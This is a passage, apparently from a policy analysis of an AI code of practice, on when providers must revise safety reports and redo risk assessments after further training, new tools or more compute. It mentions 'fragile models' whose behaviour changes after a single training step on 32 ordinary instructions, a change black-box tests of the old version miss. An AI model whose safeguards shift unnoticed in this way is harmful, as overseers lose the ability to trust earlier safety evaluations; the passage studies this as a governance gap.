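The Code also requires providers to revise their safety report if further training, new tools or more computing power at run time materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If a deliberate change to the model requires such a revision, they must finish a full new risk assessment before releasing the changed version. Providers themselves judge, in the first instance, whether a change is material. The fragile models show why black-box tests of the old version are not enough for that judgement, since a single training step on 32 ordinary instructions would look immaterial by almost any standard.
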